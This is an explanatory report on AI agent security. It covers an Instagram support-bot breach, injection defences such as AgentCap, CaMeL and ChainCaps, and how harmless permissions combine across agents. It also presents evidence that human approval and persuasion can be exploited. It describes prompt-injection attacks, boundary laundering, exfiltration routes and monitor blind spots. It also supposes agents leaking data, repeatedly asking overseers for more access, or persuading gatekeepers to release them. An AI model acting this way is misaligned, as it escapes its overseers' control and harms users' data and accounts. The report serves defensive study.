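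According to internal documents seen by the New York Times, the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. One was the dormant account of the Obama White House, which began posting messages about the current president. The filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people and dates the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Meta's count may include some legitimate owners who had reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

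Meta denied that the AI agent was at fault. In a breach notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), the company wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug elsewhere, the system did not check whether the email address someone supplied matched the one on the account. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, thought the case hardly qualified as an injection and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to something that could hand over an account in one step.

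Both explanations fit Hardy's analysis. The recovery system had authority over every Instagram account, and it let a stranger specify both the account and the address to which the code was sent. The attackers did not need to hide instructions in a document or make the model misidentify its user. A model better at detecting suspicious requests might have refused some of the attackers, but the password reset should not have depended on that detection.

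Under capability discipline, the assistant would start each chat with no access to any account. A separate program would check who the customer was and then give the assistant a capability for that customer's account only. Engineers could test the check in one small program, and a missing comparison elsewhere in the code could not open every account. The check would be no easier, because people who need account recovery have usually lost their normal means of proving who they are. According to the attackers, their method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity, even when that proof was only a code sent by text message.

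### AgentCap: a new capability for each call

ScopeGate checks calls against fixed lists. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new capability for each tool call and also takes into account where the values in the call came from. The agent has no standing permissions. Each call the model proposes includes a stated purpose. A policy engine decides whether to allow the call and, if so, signs a token. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

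The token identifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose. It has an expiry time and covers a fixed number of calls. It also records the agent's trust score, the other tokens the agent had to hold first, the groups of permissions it must not be combined with, and the audit log entry explaining the decision. Under the policy for banking tasks, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

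The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not already sandboxed the agent for earlier anomalies.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Any protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds tokens for any steps that must come first, such as checking the balance before sending money.
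7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

The check on the declared purpose offers limited protection because the model makes the declaration, and a hijacked model can falsely declare that it is paying a bill. Suresh and Gao accept this limitation and use the declaration only to stop an agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another.

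Most of the protection against confused deputies comes from the third condition, argument provenance. Whoever writes the policy marks certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment, and labels each source of text as trusted or untrusted. The user's instruction is trusted, and free text in a document the agent retrieves is not. AgentCap records which values the agent has received from which sources, and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted text supports it. If a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker's account, the payment fails because that account number appears nowhere in the trusted text. The same payment would go through if the user had asked for it. This recovers part of what Hardy's capabilities achieved, since the person with authority over the money must also be the one who says where it goes.

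The gateway then checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining calls and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and that the call matches the approved action and resource. An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session only in attenuated form. Each of these operations typically takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

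The trust score is cruder. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result cuts its score by 30%. Three in a row bring the score to about 0.27, and the system then sandboxes the agent. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money. If a company used these settings together, a single refused call would leave an agent at 0.56, and it would need about 80 normal results before it could pay anyone again. An attacker who triggered a refusal could therefore stop the agent from paying bills, even without being able to steal the money.

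Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases across simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, with attacks meant either to cause direct harm or to extract private data.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
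|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

With AgentCap, no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded, and agents' task completion rate under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the rate for unprotected agents. The difference was larger when there was no attack, with GPT-5.4 completing 7.2 percentage points fewer of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with AgentCap than without it. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to make the model write something, which no check on tools can prevent. The rest used arguments that the policy didn't protect or values from an unlabelled field.

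Those last failures show how much depends on the policy. Suresh and Gao wrote a separate one for each AgentDojo domain and another for InjecAgent. They based these on the tool descriptions and the users' tasks and froze them before the tests, so they did not tune the policies to the attacks. But they knew which tasks the agents would do, whereas a company whose staff think of new jobs for the agent every week would have to write its policies without that knowledge.

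Progent uses a model to generate the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents using it completed 68.04% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for agents using AgentCap. The generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because the calls contained values that the model had not anticipated.

The zeros also come from single runs against fixed attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that such tests often make a defence look much better than it is. Their program has a language model repeatedly rewrite an injection, given only each version's success rate. PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injected text, had blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of standard attacks on that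 agent near zero, only Progent held up against the rewritten ones. Progent restricts tool calls, as AgentCap does, and does not try to recognise malicious text, so AgentCap might well hold up too. Suresh and Gao leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the material itself determine the action, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever an email requests. The user has then authorized the email's writer to direct the agent within some limit, and the agent has to guess that limit. Such a request gives little information to a system that checks the agent's calls against the user's intentions. Ma and colleagues note that people typically delegate details to agents without spelling out every action, so these requests are not rare.

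### CaMeL: planning without reading

AgentCap lets the model read hostile text and then checks the calls it makes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the planning model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later extension, explains that the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools.

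If the manager asks the website agent to pay the hosting bill, the planning model might write a program that fetches the invoice, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and sends the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice to deploy a fraudulent web page would have no effect, because the program has no step that deploys anything.

A forged account number could still get through. To catch it, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, although the labels describe data and do not permit anything. CaMeL's structure stops an attacker from adding actions, but as with AgentCap, someone has to write a policy to stop the attacker from changing the details of an action the user wanted.

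The drawback is that the planning model has to write the program without seeing what the agent will read. That material can determine which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planning model included in advance. The model would struggle to write a program for "deal with whatever these customers are asking for" without having read the customers' messages. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) re-tested it on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, partly because writing a program takes longer than choosing a tool.

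CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent could call on a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in a database of job applications to email the applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of some applications on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which still contained the planted text. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the details to the outsider.

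Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every system of this type with more than one agent has this weakness if any of its tools can return untrusted data. Boundary laundering resembles what happened at Tymshare, where the word "BILL" was only a user's suggestion until the compiler passed it to the operating system.

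Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels for talking to each other. One carries instructions derived only from trusted text. The other carries values from untrusted sources, which never reach the receiving agent's planning model. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close, but the attack through the notification agent worked on exactly the kind of system that scored 0.2%, so an average over a benchmark's attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

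Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful. The loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to shrink as models improved, presumably because better models are better at planning around things they can't see. If that trend continues, the case for this type of design will get stronger. AgentCap was evaluated on different tests, so its figures can't be used to determine which system reduces usefulness less. With AgentCap, the model's task is easier because it can read everything and change its plan as it goes, but the policy writer has more work to do, since they have to identify every argument an attacker might want to change.

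### When the programs around the agent are the deputies

In all these cases the agent is the deputy and an outsider exploits it, but an agent can also exploit other programs. The user at Tymshare had no right to touch the billing file, and needed only its name and a program that would act on it. An AI agent with narrow grants is in the same position with any program that carries out its requests using the program's own authority. The agent can do this without intending harm, since in trying to finish a task it may discover that a request to another program works where a direct attempt failed.

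Software companies have many such programs. When a developer changes code, an automated pipeline usually tests the new version and may also put it into service. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points out that even when an agent runs in a sandbox, the pipelines it triggers often run outside it, with access to production systems and their passwords. The agent can write a script and then trigger the pipeline that runs it, which Goel calls privilege amplification. One scenario in a small experiment involved pipeline scripts that could send secrets to an outside address. Without safeguards, an agent based on GPT-5.1 behaved unsafely in all ten runs of that scenario. Goel designed it to bring out the problem, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

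If the website agent's company has a pipeline like this, the agent's authority includes whatever its code can do with the pipeline's passwords. The agent's own grants would not show this. A gateway like AgentCap's would allow the edit because both the edit and the file are permitted, and the pipeline would then run the code outside the gateway's checks.

Under Hardy's remedy, the pipeline could run each change with only the capabilities that came with the request, so code from the website agent could reach only the one server the agent may already use. But the company would have to rebuild the pipeline and every other program that takes requests from the agent. Hardy found that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes "suffered more from the combined disadvantages" than they gained, and argued that capabilities must be the foundation of the whole system. A company that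 runs a new agent on capabilities but leaves its older software unchanged has built such a mixture. To know the agent's real limit, its engineers would need to list every program the agent can address and what each will do on request, and a sufficiently able agent may find programs they missed.

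## How harmless grants combine into larger ones

Even a complete list of the programs an agent can address would not show what its grants allow in combination. Companies usually review permissions one at a time. Letting an agent read customers' emails may be reasonable, and so may letting it edit the website, but an agent that can do both can publish the emails.

Phone security researchers encountered this problem before anyone was deploying AI agents. An Android app that can read a user's contacts but can't go online may be able to pass them to an app that can. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) cites a project that checked 13 million pairs of apps for such risks. It applies the same approach to skills, the add-ons that let an agent do new jobs, by reviewing all the skills a user has installed as one set.

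### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker needs all three to steal the data, because an injected instruction tells the agent to fetch it and the outside channel delivers it to the attacker.

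The website agent has two of them from its first day. The repository holds the company's private code, perhaps with passwords that colleagues left in it, and the public website is a way out for that data because anyone can read it. Suppose the manager asks the agent to fix problems that customers report through a form on the site. Read access to the form, the most harmless-looking grant of all, lets anyone posing as a customer send the agent instructions. An attacker can write that the help page should display the contents of a certain settings file. If the agent complies, the attacker can read the file there. The agent has read a form, read its own repository and deployed to its own server, all of which it had permission to do.

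A single tool can combine all the permissions an attack needs. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and propose code changes that outsiders could see. Willison thinks MCP makes the problem worse by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, because no vendor can then check the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule with somewhat broader categories. Within a session, an agent may do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under human supervision or some other reliable check. The website agent's company could comply by having staff vet the customers' reports, keeping everything sensitive out of the agent's reach,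 or having the manager approve each deployment. Meta also accepts a one-way switch from one permitted combination to another during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then read internal files, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens them.

Willison (commenting as simonw, 2025) later objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. For instance, a forged bug report could get the website agent to deploy a fraudulent payment page. The rule also addresses only attacks from outside. An agent that leaked data in pursuit of its own goals wouldn't need an injected instruction, so vetting its input would not stop it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

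Willison considers the outside channel the easiest of the three parts to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. But finding every channel is hard. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of internet addresses, and one was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account. A researcher also got Claude to reveal a user's name, one letter at a time, by getting it to follow links on a web page. The rules permitted each visit, and only the sequence revealed the name. Anthropic has since closed that route.

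Models may also get better at ignoring injected instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in a mode where software approves the agent's actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such mode could catch a malicious software package presented as a normal step in running a project's tests. If the result holds up, the combination will be harder for outsiders to exploit, but the agent will have as much authority as before.

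### Agents that influence one another

The three parts can also be spread over several agents, so that reviewing each agent separately reveals no problem. Parisel proposes a standard called least autonomy, under which a company reviews an agent's permissions together with those of every other agent it can influence.

The analysis first identifies which agents meet. Two agents meet if one can write to a resource that the other can read, such as a shared folder. The writer can then influence the reader. Two agents also meet if they can message each other directly. Influence then runs both ways, because even an agent that only takes orders sends back results that the other reads.

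Only meetings that connect distant or sensitive parts of the company count. To measure distance, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between actions on two different resources, which Parisel calls the blast radius, is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that depends on the more sensitive resource. Resources in the same department are therefore F × 1/8 apart, and resources in different departments are F × 1/2 apart.

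If two agents interact through a shared resource, one agent's potential influence on the other is the largest distance between anything it can write and anything the other can read. If they message each other, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. Parisel draws an arrow between the agents if this number reaches a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

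Suppose the website agent's company adds two more agents, one for customer support and one for payments.

| Agent | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customer emails (Support) | Ticket queue (Support) |
| Website agent | Ticket queue (Support), code repository (Web) | Code repository (Web), expense requests (Finance) |
| Payments agent | Expense requests (Finance), bank account (Finance) | Bank account (Finance) |

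The support agent and the website agent share the ticket queue, and the website agent and the payments agent share the expense requests. In this example, the bank account has a multiplier of 1.75, everything else has a multiplier of 1, and an arrow requires an influence of at least 0.5. The support agent writes tickets in one department and the website agent reads code in another, so the influence between them is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, which meets the threshold. The website agent writes code and the payments agent reads the bank account, so the influence between them is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, which adds a second arrow.

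The support agent's effective autonomy therefore includes an action two arrows away, paying money out of the company's bank account. Its own two actions are 0.125 apart, but the actions in its effective autonomy are up to 0.875 apart. The payments agent's effective autonomy contains only its own actions, because no other agent reads what it writes.

Least autonomy requires that the actions in each agent's effective autonomy stay within a set distance of one another and that the company has explicitly allowed every arrow. It also rules out three patterns that Parisel calls collusion:

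- An agent can approve another's access and can also influence it.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its access.
- Influence connects parts of the company that policy is supposed to keep separate.

If the payments agent also approved any of the website agent's access, the company would fail this test, because the website agent can influence its own approver. In Parisel's example with ten agents, two pairs have this approval problem. All four agents are within the distance limit, so a check on each agent alone would have missed both pairs.

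Parisel states that the graph measures exposure, and does not show that an agent commands the others or that anything has happened along a path. Consecutive arrows can depend on unrelated resources, so a customer's email might affect which bug the website agent fixes without affecting its expense requests. The graph also leaves out timing and conditional approvals, and treats reading a file the same as deleting it. The results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.6, the arrow from the support agent disappears and the agent's effective autonomy shrinks to its own two actions, although nothing in the company has changed. Engineers can use the graph to decide where to look, but not to determine how much an agent could bring about.

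Some capabilities require two grants at once. If one agent can read an encrypted backup and another holds the key, neither can read the customer records on its own, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking agents separately cannot rule out such cases, and that a graph cannot represent them if each of its arrows runs from one item to one other. Parisel's method would put the backup and the key in the same effective autonomy if an arrow joined the two agents. But it would raise an alarm only if the two were far enough apart to break the distance limit, or if the arrow or the approval arrangements broke another company rule.

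### What coding agents can do alone

Parisel starts with permissions and works out what they might lead to. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, start with outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and ask which participants, alone or together, could cause each one. In their introductory example, a bank wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, nobody in the system can pay the client. If the handler can pay directly, the handler can do it alone. If a reviewer must approve the payment, both the handler and the reviewer are needed.

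Chen and colleagues call a group a minimal sufficient coalition if it can achieve the outcome and could not do so after losing any one member. For a file that the assistant can delete alone, the assistant together with the user is not a minimal coalition, because the user is unnecessary. They define three measures for a system tested on N outcomes, of which it can achieve R:

- System Authority is the share of outcomes that at least one coalition can achieve: v = R / N.
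- Authority Separation is the average number of participants that an achievable outcome requires: m̄ = (sum of m(x)) / R, where m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x.
- Principal Authority measures how much one participant p can do: a(p) = (sum of 1/d(p, x)) / N, where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes p. An outcome that p is never needed for adds zero.

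Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 599 outcomes in seven areas, including files, user accounts, software delivery and business records. They examined three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, in 13 configurations altogether. They studied the source code and ran the operations in simulated environments.

Codex can achieve 597 of the 599 outcomes in the mode where it asks the user for approval. The assistant can achieve 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279. It gets one point for each outcome it can achieve alone and half a point for each one it shares, so its Principal Authority is

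a = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user gets only the half points, which come to 0.233. The average number of participants is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467.

Codex also has a full access mode, which adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a user group. But it raises the share of outcomes the assistant can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. Someone who compared only the lists of what Codex can do in each mode would miss this increase.

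| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Average participants needed | Assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, planning mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, few confirmations | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
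| Gemini CLI, few confirmations plus model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini CLI, planning mode | 76 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, but it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as the building mode, and a single agent is enough in either mode. The planning mode keeps the command line, which can do the same work as the file editor. Gemini CLI's planning mode has no command line, and it can achieve 476 fewer outcomes than the default mode. A short list of tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little authority if one of those tools is a command line. Capability discipline would require replacing the command line with several narrower tools, which is more work for the developer and makes the agent less flexible.

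These figures describe what each configuration makes possible. They give every outcome equal weight and don't measure how often it happens or how much harm it would do. If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the system can do more than they report, or do it with fewer participants. They also count a reviewer as a full participant even if it reviews carelessly, although they note that people approve most of the requests they see.

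Their notion of authority is also narrower than Miller and Shapiro's, which includes effects an agent causes through others. The website agent's manager can deploy to the second server without help. If the company counted the manager's own tools as part of the system, the manager alone would be the minimal coalition, and the agent would score zero for that outcome even if the manager deployed whatever the agent asked for.

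### Copies and second signatures

Adding an agent to a system can duplicate authority or divide it. Chen and colleagues call the first case replication, where the new agent can do the same things independently. A Codex assistant can start further assistants with its own permissions. Each scores 0.764, the same as the original, whose score does not fall. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent for exploring code matches the main agent's score of 0.896.

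Adding a party is called separation when that party has to take part before anything happens. Gemini CLI has an optional second model that reviews the assistant's actions. In the mode with few confirmations, turning it on lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because nearly every outcome then requires both models.

If the website agent gives a helper its capability to deploy, either agent can replace the website, so an attacker needs a successful injection against only one of them. The company could split this authority by having the server accept a new version only if both the website agent and an independent checker approve it. But the checker may have authority of its own. Codex has a mode in which a model reviews requests in place of the user, and that reviewer can achieve 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself, most of which involve only reading. The second approval also gives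 less protection if the agent can influence the checker, or if both run on the same model and the same trick works on both.

### Limits shared across sub-agents

Attenuation ensures that no helper gets more authority than the website agent has, but the helpers together can still have more. Suppose the agent can spend up to $200 a month, and it starts three helpers and gives each a signed credential with the same limit. Every payment passes its check, yet the agent and its helpers can together spend $800 a month.

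To prevent this, the company has to keep the count in one place. If each helper holds a reference to the same payment program, and that program adds up all the spending, the four agents share $200 however they divide the work. Capabilities of the kind Miller and Shapiro describe share a limit this way by default, because passing on a reference doesn't copy the object it refers to. If a signed credential is copied, each copy can be used up to the full limit written in it, unless every checkpoint consults a common ledger.

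Limits on information need a running total as well. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had consented only to a limited total. The agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still did so in 20 of 60 runs, no measurable difference, because no single action looked out of place. A guard that tracked the total prevented every failure and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

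Pandey and colleagues tested one agent at a time. With several sub-agents, the guard would have to add up what all of them disclose, including sub-agents that run on another company's systems. The total also has to carry over between sessions, for the same reason that a spending limit fails if it resets with each task.

### Combinations that rules can forbid

A company can forbid a combination of capabilities if some checkpoint can detect all of them. The simplest rule is never to give one agent two particular capabilities. AgentCap's policy engine already refuses tokens that would complete a forbidden set. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they also prevent legitimate work that needs both capabilities.

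A finer rule follows the data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up industry figures on the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a mailing list. It had permission for each step, but the salaries ended up in an outgoing email. They call this permission laundering. Their system, ChainCaps, attaches to every piece of data a list B of the places it may still go. When a tool combines several inputs, the result gets the list

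B(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the destinations on every list, and Pass(tool) is a list the company sets for each tool. If salaries may appear only on the user's screen and the industry figures may go anywhere, a summary of both may appear only on the user's screen. Since each step can only remove destinations, data can reach a destination only if all of its sources permitted that destination. Exceptions require a signed token that works once.

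A language model makes this harder, because nobody can tell which of the texts it has read influenced a given sentence. ChainCaps cautiously assumes that all of them did, so everything the model reads narrows one shared list, which applies to everything it writes afterwards. If the website agent read a settings file that may not leave the company, ChainCaps would stop it from publishing anything for the rest of the session, even an unrelated spelling correction. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, starting a new session for each task reduced the share wrongly blocked from 45% to 20%.

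Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. But the protection relies on descriptions of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions, but only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. It also can't follow data that moves outside the tool calls it monitors, including through covert channels.

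### What an agent has already read

These rules control what an agent may do next, but like revocation, they cannot make it forget what it has already read. The company can delete the agent's notes and files and restart it from scratch, but then the company loses everything else the agent had learned.

An agent's knowledge can also affect its choices without appearing in them. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 if a certain busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so either offer is permitted. Only someone who compares the two runs can see that the offer depended on why the user was busy.

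They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, however intelligent the monitor is. Each run complies with the policy on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm. None of the six existing safeguards they surveyed, including CaMeL, compares runs.

The example was also shown to nine language models, one step at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight models never blocked a step, and Kimi K2.6 blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. These results don't show that agents usually behave this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the scheduling assistant, showed no such dependence in 80 trials. But a company could learn this only by running the comparison.

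Prevention is more reliable than detection here. If a small program first reduces the calendar to free and busy times, and the assistant sees nothing else, the times it offers can't depend on why someone is busy. In capability terms, the company attenuates the assistant's access to the calendar. But the assistant then can't use those reasons helpfully either, for example by leaving some time after a difficult meeting. A company could also withhold the customer list from the website agent, but it could hardly withhold how its software works or how the manager responds to requests, because the agent learns both by doing its job.

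## Authority obtained by persuading people

The website agent's job includes sending requests to the manager. The take-grant analysis did not determine which of these requests the manager would approve, so the limits on the agent depend partly on the manager's judgement.

The agent's authority includes anything the manager could grant it or do on its behalf, if some series of messages the agent can send would get the manager to agree. What the manager would agree to depends on how carefully they read, what they know and how convincing the agent is.

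An agent can also ask more than once. If the manager approves a bad request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of n bad requests succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance over twenty requests is 64%. A real manager would probably become suspicious if the same request kept coming back, but might not if it came in different forms over several months. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming, because it may sincerely believe that it needs more access, or an attacker may have injected the request.

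G is still a bound, but how much of it the agent could obtain depends on how often people approve requests they should refuse.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its coding agent, to ask users before running commands or changing files. When the company introduced auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

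A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that bad requests get through. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses all of these and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests overall. So does a reviewer who approves 97% of requests at random without reading them. Researchers have to know which requests were harmful to tell the two reviewers apart.

Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts probably concern safe commands, but thinks many users approve them by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than prompts, although they may reject a plan just because they want a different one. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions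 started with permission prompts switched off.

Prompts can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of the 105, users had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code is in that script, which the prompt doesn't show.

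### Experiments with harmful requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where a mistake would not have harmed them. People are probably more careful with their own files, but they would have to be far more careful to catch most such commands.

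Outside researchers found lower but still substantial rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review twelve agent requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the requests that broke a restriction.

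Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were arguably sensible. For example, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which could do little damage. But 35% let it read recent bank transactions, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

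The error rate was highest in the study where each tester saw only one dangerous request among many routine ones. This fits the idea that people stop reading once they expect requests to be harmless, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in real use too.

Setting rules in advance gives little protection if the rule is to ask the same person later. Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions referred back to them. Overall, their block rate for out-of-scope actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided every case.

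In these experiments the agent barely argued for its requests. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example by hiding a note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a general warning at the start noticed anything wrong, compared with 25.0% of those who got alerts that interrupted their work. Participants with advanced technical expertise did no better than the others.

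### The AI-box role-plays

The worry that a confined AI could persuade people to release it predates today's language models. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, began a series of role-plays in which he acted as an AI that could communicate only by text, and another person acted as a gatekeeper who had resolved not to release it. By Yudkowsky's account, the gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games.

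The games are weak evidence about AI systems. There were only five, the gatekeepers volunteered, a human played the AI, and no real system was at risk. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why some gatekeepers gave in. At most, the games suggest that some people who are sure they would refuse can be persuaded.

### Controlled persuasion experiments

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which being persuaded could cost people money. The researchers paid some of the 1,242 participants for answering quiz questions correctly and the others for persuading a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human persuader, and others worked alone.

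Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the answer argued for was wrong, they gave it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with human persuaders. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% for quiz takers on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People who stuck to the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards. A manager who deals with the same agent every week could learn in the same way, but only from deceptions the manager discovers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform humans overall.

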